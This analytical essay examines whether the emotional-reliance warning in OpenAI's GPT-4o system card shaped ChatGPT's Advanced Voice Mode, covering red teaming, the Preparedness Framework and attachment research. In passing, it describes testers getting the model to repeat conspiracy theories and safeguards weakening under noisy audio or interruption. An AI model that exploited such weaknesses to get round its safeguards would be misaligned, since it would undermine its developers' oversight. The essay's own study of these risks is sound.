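# The emotional-reliance warning in the GPT-4o system card and the launch of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode

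## The voice feature, the system card and the question

Advanced Voice Mode lets people talk aloud with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and hear spoken replies at close to the speed of ordinary conversation. It is based on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI announced in May 2024. The company began giving the feature to a small group of paying subscribers on 30 July 2024. On 8 August it published a safety report on the model, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which warned that a humanlike voice might lead people to treat the model as human and come to rely on it emotionally.

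OpenAI was thus describing a risk in a product it had just started to ship. Did the warning change the voice feature, or did it only accompany the release? This can be hard to tell from outside, because OpenAI kept altering the feature for two years and may have had commercial, legal or technical reasons unrelated to the warning.

### Two ways to build a talking chatbot

ChatGPT could talk before GPT-4o existed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* date the first voice feature to 25 September 2023, when subscribers to the paid Plus plan got it. Free users got it that November. This older feature, Standard Voice Mode, passed every exchange through three separate models, which OpenAI described in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). A simple model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 (the company's language models at the time) wrote an answer to the transcript, and a third model turned that answer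 into sound. The average delay was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

A less obvious drawback than the delay was that only words passed from one model to the next. If someone said "I'm fine" in a voice close to tears, GPT-4 received only the two words. It also received no sign that a second person was in the room or that a train was going past. Its output was limited to text too, so it could write "ha ha" but could not laugh, sing or put feeling into a sentence.

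OpenAI trained GPT-4o (the "o" stands for "omni") as a single neural network for text, images and sound. The model can take in and produce audio without a transcript in between, so it can respond to a speaker's tone and express tone in its answer. OpenAI says it can respond to speech in as little as 232 milliseconds and takes 320 milliseconds on average, which the company compares to human response times in conversation. That average is about seventeen times faster than the chain of models that voice mode used with GPT-4.

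Laughter and pauses follow fairly directly from this design, because a network that produces sound can produce a chuckle or a hesitation the same way it produces a word. Interruption depends more on speed and on the software around the model, because cutting in on a speaker is only worthwhile if the reply comes at once. In its release post of 30 July 2024, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode* (2024), OpenAI promised that users could interrupt at any time and that the voice "senses and responds to your emotions".

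The conversation still went in turns, though. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a tiny separate model, the turn detector, had to detect that the user had finished before the large model could start work. The detector relied on silence, so according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), a short pause for thought or background noise could make Advanced Voice Mode speak at the wrong moment. GPT-Live, the family of voice models that became ChatGPT's default in July 2026, has no turn detector. It takes in sound continuously while producing it, a design engineers call full-duplex, and it can murmur "mhmm" while the user is still speaking. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, it passes the work to another model while continuing the conversation.

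Each of these steps made the software talk more like a person. OpenAI was selling the same humanlike quality that it warned about in the system card. A mitigation aimed at emotional reliance might well have made the product less attractive, which is one reason to examine closely whether the company adopted any.

### The card and the rules around it

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a model, describing the model's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI had already written cards for GPT-4 and for the version that accepts images. The GPT-4o card concentrates on speech, and OpenAI presented it as consistent with voluntary commitments it had made to the White House.

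Part of the evidence in the card comes from red teaming, in which people deliberately look for harmful or unexpected behaviour in a model before release. OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, in four phases from early March to late June 2024. In the first phase, ten people tested single exchanges with early versions of the model. In the last, 65 people held extended live conversations through Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app. The testers covered subjects including anthropomorphism, the attributing of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human.

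The system card has a table that pairs six voice risks with mitigations, which are changes to training, software or product rules meant to reduce a named risk. One risk is that the model might speak in an unapproved voice. In rare cases during testing, it started to imitate the user's voice. OpenAI responded by training the model on a handful of preset voices and adding a second program that blocks the output if the voice departs from the chosen one. The table does not include emotional reliance, which OpenAI discussed later in the card, under societal impacts.

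OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a set of internal rules that tie a model's release to its scores on a few severe risks. In 2024 there were four: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (roughly, a model's ability to copy or improve itself without human help), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rates each risk low, medium, high or critical, and the worst rating becomes the model's overall rating. The web edition of OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) states at the top that only a model that scores medium or below after mitigation may be released. GPT-4o scored medium on persuasion and low on the other three, so its overall rating was medium. OpenAI had given it the same overall rating in a scorecard dated 8 May 2024, three months before the system card and before anyone outside testing had used the new voice.

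Emotional reliance is not one of the four risks. Persuasion is the closest, but OpenAI tested the voice's persuasiveness by measuring how far audio clips and conversations shifted people's political preferences. In a study with more than 3,800 participants, conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human, and its audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones. The voice was therefore rated low, and the medium rating for persuasion came from text. A user could become deeply attached to the voice without affecting these results. So if concern about emotional reliance did lead OpenAI to hold the feature back, someone made that judgement; the framework's release rule did not require it. The framework still does not track emotional reliance, and it has since dropped persuasion. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists three tracked categories, which are biological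 and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

### The order of events

The main dates are these:

- 13 May 2024: OpenAI demonstrates GPT-4o's voice, but releases only its text and image abilities.
- 25 June 2024: OpenAI postpones the limited release of the voice feature by a month.
- 30 July 2024: The limited release to a small group of Plus subscribers begins.
- 8 August 2024: OpenAI publishes the system card.
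- 24 September 2024: OpenAI announces the wide release, to all Plus and Team subscribers outside much of Europe.
- 8 July 2026: GPT-Live replaces Advanced Voice Mode as the default voice of ChatGPT.

Ordinary users could not use the new voice for eleven weeks after the demonstration. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) recorded in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* that people who tapped the headphones icon in the app still got the old chain of three models, and that on 16 May OpenAI added a notice that a new Voice Mode was coming. OpenAI had meant to start the limited release in late June. In its post announcing the delay, which Engadget reproduced in *OpenAI has delayed its seductive ChatGPT voice assistants* (2024), OpenAI planned the wider release for the autumn. Reuters reported in *OpenAI starts roll-out of advanced voice mode to some ChatGPT Plus users* (2024)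 that the limited release had started on the new schedule.

The card came out nine days after the limited release began and almost seven weeks before the wide one. OpenAI had planned this timing. On the day of the limited release, it promised a detailed safety report for early August (iClarified, 2024). The wide release followed in September, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers* lists the places initially left out, including the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

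The concern behind the warning could have affected the limited release, even though the warning itself was published too late to do so. OpenAI wrote that the first signs had appeared during early testing, which included the red teaming that ran from March to June, so staff could have acted on them well before the public read about them. The concern may therefore have influenced anything OpenAI did to the voice feature from the spring of 2024 onward, including the June delay and the decision to start with a small group. The publication itself could have influenced only what happened from 8 August onward.

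OpenAI set 3 April 2026 as the last day for GPT-4o on any ChatGPT plan, but Advanced Voice Mode outlasted the model. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, reports that OpenAI will retire both older voice modes on 11 December 2026, though Advanced Voice Mode will remain for live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can handle them. This leaves a little over two years of product history in which to look for effects.

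### What would count as an effect

A warning can affect a product at four levels, and much confusion comes from treating evidence of an effect at one level as evidence of an effect at another.

A release effect, the strongest kind, means that the warning led the company to launch later, launch to fewer people, or hold back a capability. With a design effect, the launch goes ahead but the product changes. For example, the voice might sound less intimate, or the app might suggest a break after a long session. A testing effect leaves the product as it was but changes what the company knows about it, through research on users or new tests required for later models. A publication effect means only that the warning is on the record, where outsiders can cite it.

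An effect at one level can lead to an effect at another. A test that OpenAI creates one year may reveal a fault that it trains away the next, so that a change in testing leads to a change in design. The effect may also stop at testing. OpenAI ended the card's discussion of emotional reliance by saying it intended to study the matter further, which is a promise about testing and commits the company to nothing at the other two levels. Two years later, the red teamers for GPT-Live did have emotional reliance on their list, so something happened at the testing level, but this doesn't show whether the 2024 warning was the cause.

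A change should be credited to the warning only if it came after the concern arose and addresses that concern rather than another risk in the same report. Someone in a position to know, such as an OpenAI employee or the company in a document, should also have given the concern as the reason for the change.

The timing check rules out the least, since nearly everything in the life of the product came after the spring of 2024. The second check rules out more. During the limited release, OpenAI instructed the voice not to sing at all, which might have made it a little harder to fall for, but the card lists the instruction as a mitigation for copyright, so it can't be credited to the emotional-reliance warning. The third check is needed for the June delay, which came at the right time and added a month of safety work that might have included almost anything. VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's reasons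 for the delay, which were better refusal of certain content, a better user experience, and infrastructure that could serve millions of people. Emotional reliance is not among them, and though the phrase "certain content" is too vague to rule it out, that vagueness is not evidence that OpenAI worked on it.

These checks tend towards finding no effect, because companies seldom write down why they dropped a feature or softened a voice. If an engineer read the red teamers' notes and changed a training target without announcing it, outsiders would have no evidence of the connection. Reasons given in public may instead overstate the effect, because a company has an interest in describing an ordinary product decision as a safety measure. A change that passes the first two checks but fails the third is best treated as a possible but unproven effect.

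OpenAI suggested that audio might increase the risk of emotional reliance beyond the attachment people already form to a chatbot they type to. If a humanlike voice in fact makes people no more dependent than text does, leaving the voice alone was reasonable, and a colder one would have taken something away from users for no benefit. But if OpenAI's warning was right, the decision looks much worse, because the company had identified the problem before most of its customers had heard the voice.

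## What was known about voice and attachment before the launch

None of the studies that OpenAI cited on trust and dependence had followed people who talked aloud with a general-purpose chatbot. To predict that a humanlike voice could make users emotionally reliant, the company had to piece together findings from other settings. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People respond to social cues from a machine much as they respond to the same cues from a person.
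2. A voice carries cues that text lacks, such as tone, hesitation and laughter.
3. These cues make people trust the system more than its reliability warrants.
4. People who trust a system and enjoy talking to it come back, and enough warm exchanges can become a habit or a bond.

By 2024, there was some research on every step. It was strongest on the claim that people respond socially to machines and thinnest on the claim that a voice makes them trust a machine too much.

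### Social responses to machines

Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, spent much of the 1990s testing whether people apply the manners of ordinary conversation to computers. In a 1994 experiment, he and two colleagues had talking computers tutor people, test them and then assess the tutoring. Participants treated two voices as two separate parties even when both came from the same machine.

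In 1999, Nass and other colleagues published two experiments, with 30 people in each, on whether people are polite to computers. Participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when that computer asked for them than when they answered on paper or on an identical computer next to it, much as people soften their criticism when the person they are judging asks for it. People were polite both in the experiment that used text and in the one that used speech.

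According to Monti's (2026) summary of this research, people attribute agency to technology while fully aware that it is a machine, and even those who reject the idea in principle apply social rules to computers without thinking. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) describes anthropomorphism as an automatic process that can occur even when a system has no obvious humanlike features. If that is right, reminding users that the voice belongs to an AI may not change much, since they already know it. The paper does not consider anthropomorphism harmful in itself, but treats humanlike features as a hazard, meaning a condition that creates the potential for later harm.

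The politeness experiments slightly weaken the argument about voice. If plain text on a 1990s screen was enough to make people polite, then a text-only chatbot will also set off social responses. Being polite during one laboratory session is also very different from missing a chatbot when it is gone.

### What a voice adds

Listeners form an impression of a speaker from pitch, emphasis and rhythm as well as from the words, so a spoken answer gives them more to react to than a typed one. They tend to hear a lower-pitched voice as more competent and more dominant, according to research reviewed in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, 2024). OpenAI cited only two works on the separate question of whether voice makes people trust a machine more: that paper and an older book chapter on trust between people.

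The chapter *A Voice Is Worth a Thousand Words* (Waber, Williams and colleagues, 2011) has little bearing on the claim about voice and attachment. It used computers to pick out signals in speech, because people can't easily fill in a questionnaire in the middle of a conversation, and examined how these signals relate to interpersonal trust. According to *Convey trust with voice, professor urges* (Catt, 2010), the team recorded 29 nurses passing information to one another in the break room of a surgical unit and used algorithms to measure the pitch and volume of their voices. Nurses who trusted more spoke with more emphasis. Velner, Truong and Evers (2021) suggest that this pattern may appear only in first encounters or after someone has broken trust.

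The chapter is about how a speaker's trust shows in their voice. Applied to ChatGPT, it would suggest at most that an emphatic voice sounds as though it trusts the user. Concluding that the user will trust ChatGPT in return requires assuming that listeners notice the signal, that they return the trust, and that they do so even for a machine, which the evidence from nurses doesn't address.

Dubiel and colleagues compared a standard synthetic voice, which software assembles from fragments of recorded speech, with two neural voices, which a trained network generates and which sound much more natural. Fifty listeners found the neural voices easier to understand, more enjoyable and better suited to suggesting meals. Another 101 people then made four choices, each time picking the more appealing of two meals. For 28 of them, the standard voice read every option. The other 73 heard one option in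 the standard voice and the other in a neural voice, and the researchers varied which voice read which option.

People tended to choose the meals the neural voice had offered, an effect that Dubiel and colleagues rate as small to medium. When asked what had influenced them, participants ranked the way the assistant presented the meal lowest of seven factors, below the ingredients and their past experience with similar dishes. How much they said the voice mattered also had no clear relation to how often they followed it. This is the study's most worrying finding, because people can't easily guard against an influence they don't notice.

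The statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. Dubiel and colleagues report a p-value of 0.033, which means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time if the voice had no effect. But the test's sample size is 146, twice the 73 people who heard both kinds of voice. It seems to count each person twice, once for the number of meals they picked in the neural voice and once for the number in the standard voice. Each person made four choices, so either number determines the other, and counting both adds no information. If each person counts once, the same kind of test gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

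The standard voice spoke at 100 words a minute and the neural voices at 150 and 180, so listeners may simply have disliked the slow one. Dubiel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not identify which property of the voice caused the effect. They also measured choices between meals, not trust. In contrast, the one comparison of trust they mention, by Do and colleagues, found that people considered the plainer synthetic voice more trustworthy than the neural one.

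### Bonds with a companion app

Most of the evidence on lasting attachment came from studies of Replika, a chatbot its makers advertise as "The AI companion who cares" (quoted in Monti). OpenAI cited two papers on Replika by the same three University of Toledo researchers, though its reference list names the wrong co-authors for one of the papers. *Exploring relationship development with social chatbots* (Pentina, Hancock and Xie, 2022) used qualitative and quantitative methods to study how people form relationships with Replika. Its main concepts include anthropomorphism, authenticity and attachment.

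Xie, Pentina and Hancock (2023) studied dependence directly in *Friend, mentor, lover*. They interviewed active Replika users, built a model from the interviews, and tested it with a survey of current users. In the model, loneliness, trust and a tendency to see the chatbot as a person lead people to engage with it more. Engagement builds the relationship and can also lead to psychological dependence. The same amount of engagement deepens the relationship more for someone who is already attached. A voice that answers in a third of a second could plausibly increase engagement by making long conversations easier to start and harder to leave, but the study did not test this.

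An earlier paper, Xie and Pentina's *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*, interpreted interviews with 14 Replika users through attachment theory, which explains how people come to rely on particular others for comfort and security. Interviews like these can show that such bonds exist and what they feel like, but not how common they are. The survey asked only current users, so it left out everyone who had tried Replika and lost interest. It is also hard to tell from a survey whether heavy use makes people dependent or whether people prone to dependence use the app heavily. Monti reports that lonely people are more likely to anthropomorphise, so loneliness could partly explain both heavy use and dependence.

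Researchers disagreed about whether these relationships were harmful overall. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius (2022) examined users' own reports for signs that emotional dependence on Replika harmed their mental health, but noted that most existing research pointed to good outcomes. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), which also studied regular Replika users, concluded that the negative view of AI's effect on social health is too simplistic. Both papers could be right, because an app can help most of its users and still harm some of them.

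People became attached to Replika, which is also mainly a messaging app. This makes it more plausible that they would become attached to ChatGPT, but it also means attachment does not need a humanlike voice.

### Warnings about general assistants

Researchers at Google DeepMind had written about these risks in AI systems more broadly. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), which the system card also cites, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues argued that developers can't tell whether a system is safe by testing only what the model produces. They proposed testing at three layers: the model's capabilities, its interaction with people, and its effects on society. Their example is misinformation. A capability test can show that a model makes false statements, but whether anyone believes them depends on who is using it and how the app presents the answers. Wider damage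 depends on things like whether trusted institutions check facts.

Emotional reliance fits this scheme well. A capability test could count how often a model claims to have feelings for the user, but it would take a study of users to show whether they come to depend on the model, and larger-scale research to show whether they see less of their friends. Weidinger and colleagues mention companionship as an existing use, citing the first Replika paper, but make no prediction about voice. They also argue that evaluation must have real consequences, which is relevant to whether OpenAI's warning had any effect.

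In April 2024, the month before the voice demonstration, Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more direct forecast, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. It warns that humanlike cues and long-lasting interaction may make users emotionally dependent on assistants. Dependence may impair users' ability to decide freely and leave them open to manipulation. They may also disclose things they would otherwise keep private, or come to feel responsible for the assistant's well-being. This is very close to OpenAI's own warning, and it concerns assistants, whereas the Replika research concerns companions. However, the forecast was based on reasoning, not on a trial of a talking assistant.

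Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told an audience at the Atlantic Festival in Washington that developers might design AI systems "in the wrong way and they become extremely addictive". The quotation comes second-hand from The Blaze's *AI could become 'extremely addictive' and 'enslave' people*, which took it from the Epoch Times. CryptoPolitan's *Open AI Executive Highlights Risks of AI Addiction and Human Subjugation* reported the story on 1 October 2023, six days after OpenAI first gave ChatGPT a voice. In the remarks quoted by The Blaze, Murati does not mention voice or attachment, but she describes addiction as a result of bad design, which implies that a company could design against it. She also says that developers still had a lot to learn about the risk.

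Outsiders connected voice with emotional attachment as soon as they saw the May 2024 demonstration. An article in The Conversation that week described a voice that told jokes, giggled, flirted and sang. People, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately compared it to *Her*, a 2013 film in which a man falls in love with an AI system. The article warned that as AI gets better at imitating emotion, users are more likely to form deep attachments, which could lead to over-reliance and manipulation.

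The concern was public well before the system card came out. If OpenAI made the voice less flirtatious after May 2024, it might have been responding to press coverage of its demonstration rather than to anything its testers found.

### From companion apps to ChatGPT

A smaller share of ChatGPT users than Replika users would probably become attached, because Replika users chose a product that promises companionship, while many people open ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet or plan a trip. But ChatGPT is much larger. *Chatbots as social companions* puts Replika at an estimated 2 million users in March 2023. If one person in a thousand became dependent on a service with 100 million users, that would be 100,000 people. A general assistant also reaches people who would never download a companion app and have no reason to expect to become attached.

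Earlier research made emotional reliance a serious possibility, and OpenAI was right to raise it, but the research did not show that voice would make reliance worse than text would. Nobody had shown that a humanlike voice increases trust in a chatbot over weeks of use, and the best evidence of dependence came from an app where people mostly type.

The research gave OpenAI's engineers little guidance on what to change. They could have made the voice flatter, cut the laughter or limited conversation length, but no study in the card's reference list compares such options. Even in late 2025, *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* found no standard method for evaluating humanlike features.

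OpenAI could have run an experiment that randomly assigned people to talk or type to the same chatbot for several weeks, then measured how lonely and dependent they were. The eleven weeks between the demonstration and the limited release would have been long enough for a month-long trial, although the company was still changing the model for part of that time. Researchers published a similar trial in 2025.

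## What the system card says about emotional reliance

OpenAI's warning is on page 20 of the card, under the heading "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance", and runs to six paragraphs and a little over 300 words. Only one claim describes something OpenAI had observed. The others are predictions, and OpenAI qualified almost all of them with words like "may", "might" and "potentially".

### The claims in order

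OpenAI first thought that GPT-4o's audio might lead people to anthropomorphize the model more, because speaking with it is more like dealing with a person than typing is. Language models also sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination, and OpenAI expected that a humanlike voice could lead people to overtrust the model even more.

Misplaced trust and emotional reliance are different problems. Someone can believe a voice about a train time without feeling anything for it, or grow fond of a chatbot while checking every fact it gives them. OpenAI discussed the two together without explaining how one would lead to the other. It defined anthropomorphism but not emotional reliance, which it would have to define before it could set a limit on it. It acknowledged that it needed more research to define the risk concretely.

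The system card reports one observation, from early testing by red teamers and inside the company. OpenAI noticed people using language that might suggest they were forming a connection with the model, and gave one example: "This is our last day together." It considered these instances benign but wanted to know how such effects develop over longer periods and among more varied users. It did not report how many people spoke this way, how often, or whether the quoted person was an outside tester or an employee.

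The remark is hard to interpret. Outside testers had access only for a limited time, so it could be a plain statement of fact or a joke. It could also be a test, since anthropomorphism was one of the topics the testers covered, and a diligent tester might say something sentimental to see how the model would reply. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that testers also told the model "I'll miss you", which is harder to read as a remark about the schedule. Whatever the testers meant, their situation was unusual, since subscribers in August 2024 had no scheduled last day with the voice.

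OpenAI wrote that users might form social relationships with the model and need other people less, which could help the lonely but might affect healthy relationships. In a footnote, it added that they might do so by preference or because they lack other options. The distinction matters because the same hours of use could be good for one person and bad for another. A housebound widower who talks to ChatGPT every evening may have nobody to neglect, while a student who does the same may be avoiding his flatmates. OpenAI therefore could not identify which users to protect from a study that only counted hours.

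The prediction about manners is the most speculative. Users can interrupt ChatGPT whenever they like, and OpenAI suggested that doing so over a long period might influence social norms, since interrupting people at will is rude. The politeness experiments of the 1990s found that people apply their manners to computers. OpenAI proposed that habits might also carry over from computers to people, but it cited no study of that. It had advertised interruption as a feature nine days earlier, so mitigating this risk would have meant removing one of the new voice's main improvements over the old one.

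The last prediction concerns memory and tools. OpenAI wrote that a model that completes tasks and remembers personal details creates both "a compelling product experience" and a potential for over-reliance and dependence. This risk is not specific to voice, because a text chatbot can also do both. The claim also seems to cover practical dependence, such as being unable to plan a week without the assistant, as much as emotional dependence. It is the most candid sentence in the warning, because OpenAI attributed the product's appeal and its danger to the same features.

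OpenAI closed by promising to also study how combining audio with its other features may drive behaviour. It gave no date or method, and it did not say what result would lead it to change the product. It followed up with two studies of emotional use of ChatGPT, conducted with the MIT Media Lab.

### How the testers worked

OpenAI ran the red teaming that contributed to the observation in four phases, each with a more finished model. In the first, ten testers tried single exchanges. In the second, 30 testers used versions with early safety mitigations, could also show the model images, and held some longer conversations. In the third, 65 testers held longer conversations with candidates for release that had improved mitigations. In the fourth, 65 testers talked to the final candidates in the iPhone app.

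The four testing phases had 170 places in total, and OpenAI says more than 100 people took part, so some testers probably joined more than one phase. They used an internal tool in the first three phases and used the voice roughly as customers would only in the fourth. All four phases together took less than four months, so nobody can have used the finished product for long.

The testers came from 29 countries and reported expertise in fields including psychology, sociology and human-computer interaction. OpenAI asked them to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and try to get around the mitigations. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the company's own teams generally first decide which areas to test, and outside testers then refine or broaden the list. Staff may therefore have been thinking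 about anthropomorphism before any tester mentioned a last day, though the topic could also have come from the testers.

Ahmad and colleagues also explain how OpenAI uses testers' findings. Testers usually record a prompt with the model's answer, or a whole conversation, then categorize the problem and rate how serious it is. Staff can then build automated tests from these records to check whether a model behaves as intended. As an example of a new risk that testers found in GPT-4o, Ahmad and colleagues cite the model's imitation of the user's voice. This risk suits the procedure well because anyone who listens to the recording can hear that the voice has changed.

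Testing a model's output is a poor way to assess emotional reliance because, as Weidinger and colleagues had argued, it can't show what happens to users. Ahmad and colleagues consider outside testers particularly valuable when reliable benchmarks don't exist yet and nobody has enough experience with a system to know what an ideal benchmark would measure. This was true of emotional reliance in 2024. By this standard, the testers had done their part once someone noticed language that might indicate users were forming connections with the model, and the next step was up to OpenAI.

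OpenAI's method of scoring audio would have made that step harder. To reuse its existing tests, OpenAI converted written prompts into synthetic speech, played them to GPT-4o and scored only the words of the reply, except where it had to judge the sound itself, as with voice imitation. Scoring the words can detect the model declaring its love, but not a sigh, a giggle or a tender tone. OpenAI also noted that synthetic prompts may not represent the intonation and emotional tone of real users. The standard tests therefore missed much of what separates talking from typing, the part of the product that OpenAI suspected of increasing attachment.

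### How OpenAI treated other voice risks

OpenAI says it prepared the model for release by identifying risks, turning them into measurements and building mitigations. It took several voice risks through all three steps, but for emotional reliance it published only the first, identifying the risk. The table compares OpenAI's treatment of emotional reliance with its treatment of the six risks for which it listed mitigations.

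| Risk | What OpenAI did | Result it published |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised voice generation | Trained the model on preset voices and added a classifier that blocks any other voice | Recall of 1.0; precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages |
| Speaker identification | Trained the model to refuse to identify people by voice | Correct refusals rose from 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Guesses about a speaker's traits | Trained the model to refuse or hedge | Correct responses rose from 0.60 to 0.84 |
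| Disallowed content in speech | Ran a moderation classifier on transcripts of both sides of the conversation | Not-unsafe score of 0.93 in audio, against 0.95 in text |
| Erotic and violent speech | Blocked the reply if a transcript of the user's words contained such language | None |
| Copyrighted content | Trained refusals, filtered out music and told the model not to sing | None |
| Emotional reliance | Listed no mitigation and planned further study | None |

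A classifier here is a separate program that sorts speech or text into allowed and forbidden. Recall is the share of real violations it catches, so 1.0 means it caught every meaningful departure from the chosen voice in OpenAI's internal tests. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, so 0.96 means about one alarm in 25 is false. A false alarm can cut off a harmless conversation, and OpenAI accepted those interruptions for the sake of safety.

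The scores are less reliable than they appear. For disallowed content, the web edition of the card gives 1.0 for audio and 0.99 for text, while the PDF of the same date gives 0.93 and 0.95. But even a doubtful score makes a company more accountable, because outsiders can ask why if it later falls. OpenAI published no such score for emotional reliance until much later, though by July 2026 it was including one in tests of its voice models.

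The six other risks are all faults in what the model says or sings, whereas reliance develops in the user. That explains the lack of a classifier, but OpenAI could still have filled the empty row with rules for the model's side of the relationship, such as never telling users that it misses them. OpenAI also did not always wait for measurements before acting. It restricted erotic and violent speech on the grounds that such content "may be more evocative or harmful" aloud than in text. The reliance warning likewise predicts that voice makes an existing problem worse.

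Blocking erotic requests was easier for OpenAI than making the voice less engaging would have been. OpenAI already had a text moderation classifier that it could run on transcripts, and policies against some of this content. The block also affected only a narrow kind of conversation, while a less engaging voice would have affected all of them. The erotic filter may also have prevented some romantic attachments, but OpenAI gave a different reason for it, so it doesn't count as a response to the reliance warning.

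The main safety chapter has a separate list of risks and limitations that testing had revealed and for which mitigations were "nascent or still in development". For instance, safeguards seemed to weaken when the audio was noisy or someone interrupted the model, and testers could get it to repeat conspiracy theories aloud. OpenAI discussed emotional reliance under "Societal Impacts" instead, although it seems to fit this list, since testing had turned up possible signs of it and OpenAI had no remedy to report. The simplest explanation is that no mitigation was in development, or none that OpenAI was ready to describe.

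The other subjects under that heading are health, science and under-represented languages. OpenAI ran 22 text-based evaluations of the model's clinical knowledge and published scores in five African languages. For science, it gave worked examples instead of scores. So OpenAI measured some of what it classed as societal impacts, mainly the model's abilities, for which question sets existed or were fairly easy to write. The passage on emotional reliance contains no measurements. In the web edition's introductory summary, OpenAI named five of the risks it had evaluated, and reliance was not among them.

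### Why no release rule applied

OpenAI's rule against releasing a model rated above medium came from its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which deals only with catastrophic risk. The framework defines this as a risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. Dependence on a chatbot might conceivably harm many people severely, but a few friendly remarks from testers were far from enough to show that.

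Of the risks the framework tracks, persuasion is the closest to emotional reliance. The framework defines it as convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them. A model rates low if it is about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and medium if it matches typical human content, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. It rates high if it is as persuasive as what OpenAI calls a country-wide change agent, and critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

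OpenAI set the thresholds for its voice study in advance. As the 65% figure implies, conversations with the model affected political preferences less than conversations with a human. The chart in the web edition puts the immediate effects at 5.74% and 8.85%, respectively. A week later, they had fallen to 0.82% and 1.78%, and the effect of the audio clips had fallen from 6.08% to slightly below zero. These results are reassuring about the risk of a single conversation or clip changing votes, but reliance would build up through repeated conversations, which the study did not cover.

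OpenAI rated voice as low risk for persuasion and text as medium, but these ratings don't show that voice was less persuasive, because OpenAI tested the two differently. In the text study, it compared the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The model's were no more persuasive overall, but they did better in three of twelve cases, which put text just over the threshold for medium. In the voice study, OpenAI measured preferences between hypothetical parties and compared the model with human speech. Neither study had people both hear and read the same words, which would test whether a humanlike voice makes people trust a model more.

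The framework contains an idea for a more relevant experiment. To illustrate a persuasion scorecard, OpenAI imagined long-term, one-to-one conversations with a digital "friend", and asked whether people's political beliefs would shift more if the friend was a model than if it was a real person. The example was hypothetical, with the letters X and Y in place of results, and OpenAI considered friendship only as a means of persuasion. But it shows that someone at OpenAI had thought of testing the effects of a lasting relationship with a chatbot eight months before the card was published. OpenAI reported no such test of GPT-4o's voice in the card.

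OpenAI could have added emotional reliance to the framework's list of tracked risks, which it expected to grow. The company's Preparedness team was to watch for new risks and argue for their inclusion. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, would assess the case, and OpenAI's leadership would make a decision that the board could reverse. OpenAI mentioned no such proposal when it described how it applied the framework to GPT-4o.

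A reliance category probably would not have stopped the release on the evidence OpenAI had. The company had described the testers' remarks as benign, so it could easily have justified a low rating, and even a medium rating would have allowed the launch. But a category would have forced OpenAI to write down how much dependence was too much and to rate each new voice against that limit. OpenAI could also have changed the limit later. When it revised the framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

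### What the text reveals about decisions

The card is good evidence that by 8 August 2024, and probably by the end of June, people at OpenAI had considered that the voice might make users dependent. The company cannot plausibly describe later cases of attachment as something nobody there had thought of.

The system card does not mention making the voice cooler to prevent attachment, which suggests, but does not establish, that OpenAI did not do so. OpenAI called its list of voice risks illustrative and non-exhaustive, so it could have left out a mitigation. But developers get credit for the safeguards they describe in system cards, and OpenAI included even a temporary instruction not to sing. It would have had good reason to mention a cooler voice alongside the warning. The main reason for doubt is that staff may have treated the voice's warmth as a matter of style and changed it without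 involving the safety team.

The card contains even less about the reasons for OpenAI's decisions. It doesn't reveal whether anyone argued for a longer delay because of what testers had said, or whether staff drafted the warning before or after the company settled on a launch date. OpenAI could have published the same six paragraphs whether the safety team had asked for changes to the voice and been overruled or nobody had asked for any.

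A copy of the card that OpenAI posted in October 2024, after the wide release, has the same passage word for word. OpenAI added no findings or mitigations, even after more than two months of use by paying subscribers. It may simply not have revised the text before reposting it, so the identical wording is only weak evidence that the company's position had not changed.

### Reactions in August 2024

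Several large news organisations treated the few lines on reliance as the main news in a document mostly about other risks. Duffy's CNN report, *OpenAI worries people may become emotionally reliant on its new ChatGPT voice*, opened with the possibility that people would depend on ChatGPT for companionship. Agence France-Presse and the New York Times also ran stories about it. A passage from The Verge, reproduced in beSpacific's *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is ‘medium’ risk*, led with the overall rating and gave voice cloning, erotic and violent content, and copyrighted audio as examples of what testers had examined. That selection is closer to the card's emphasis.

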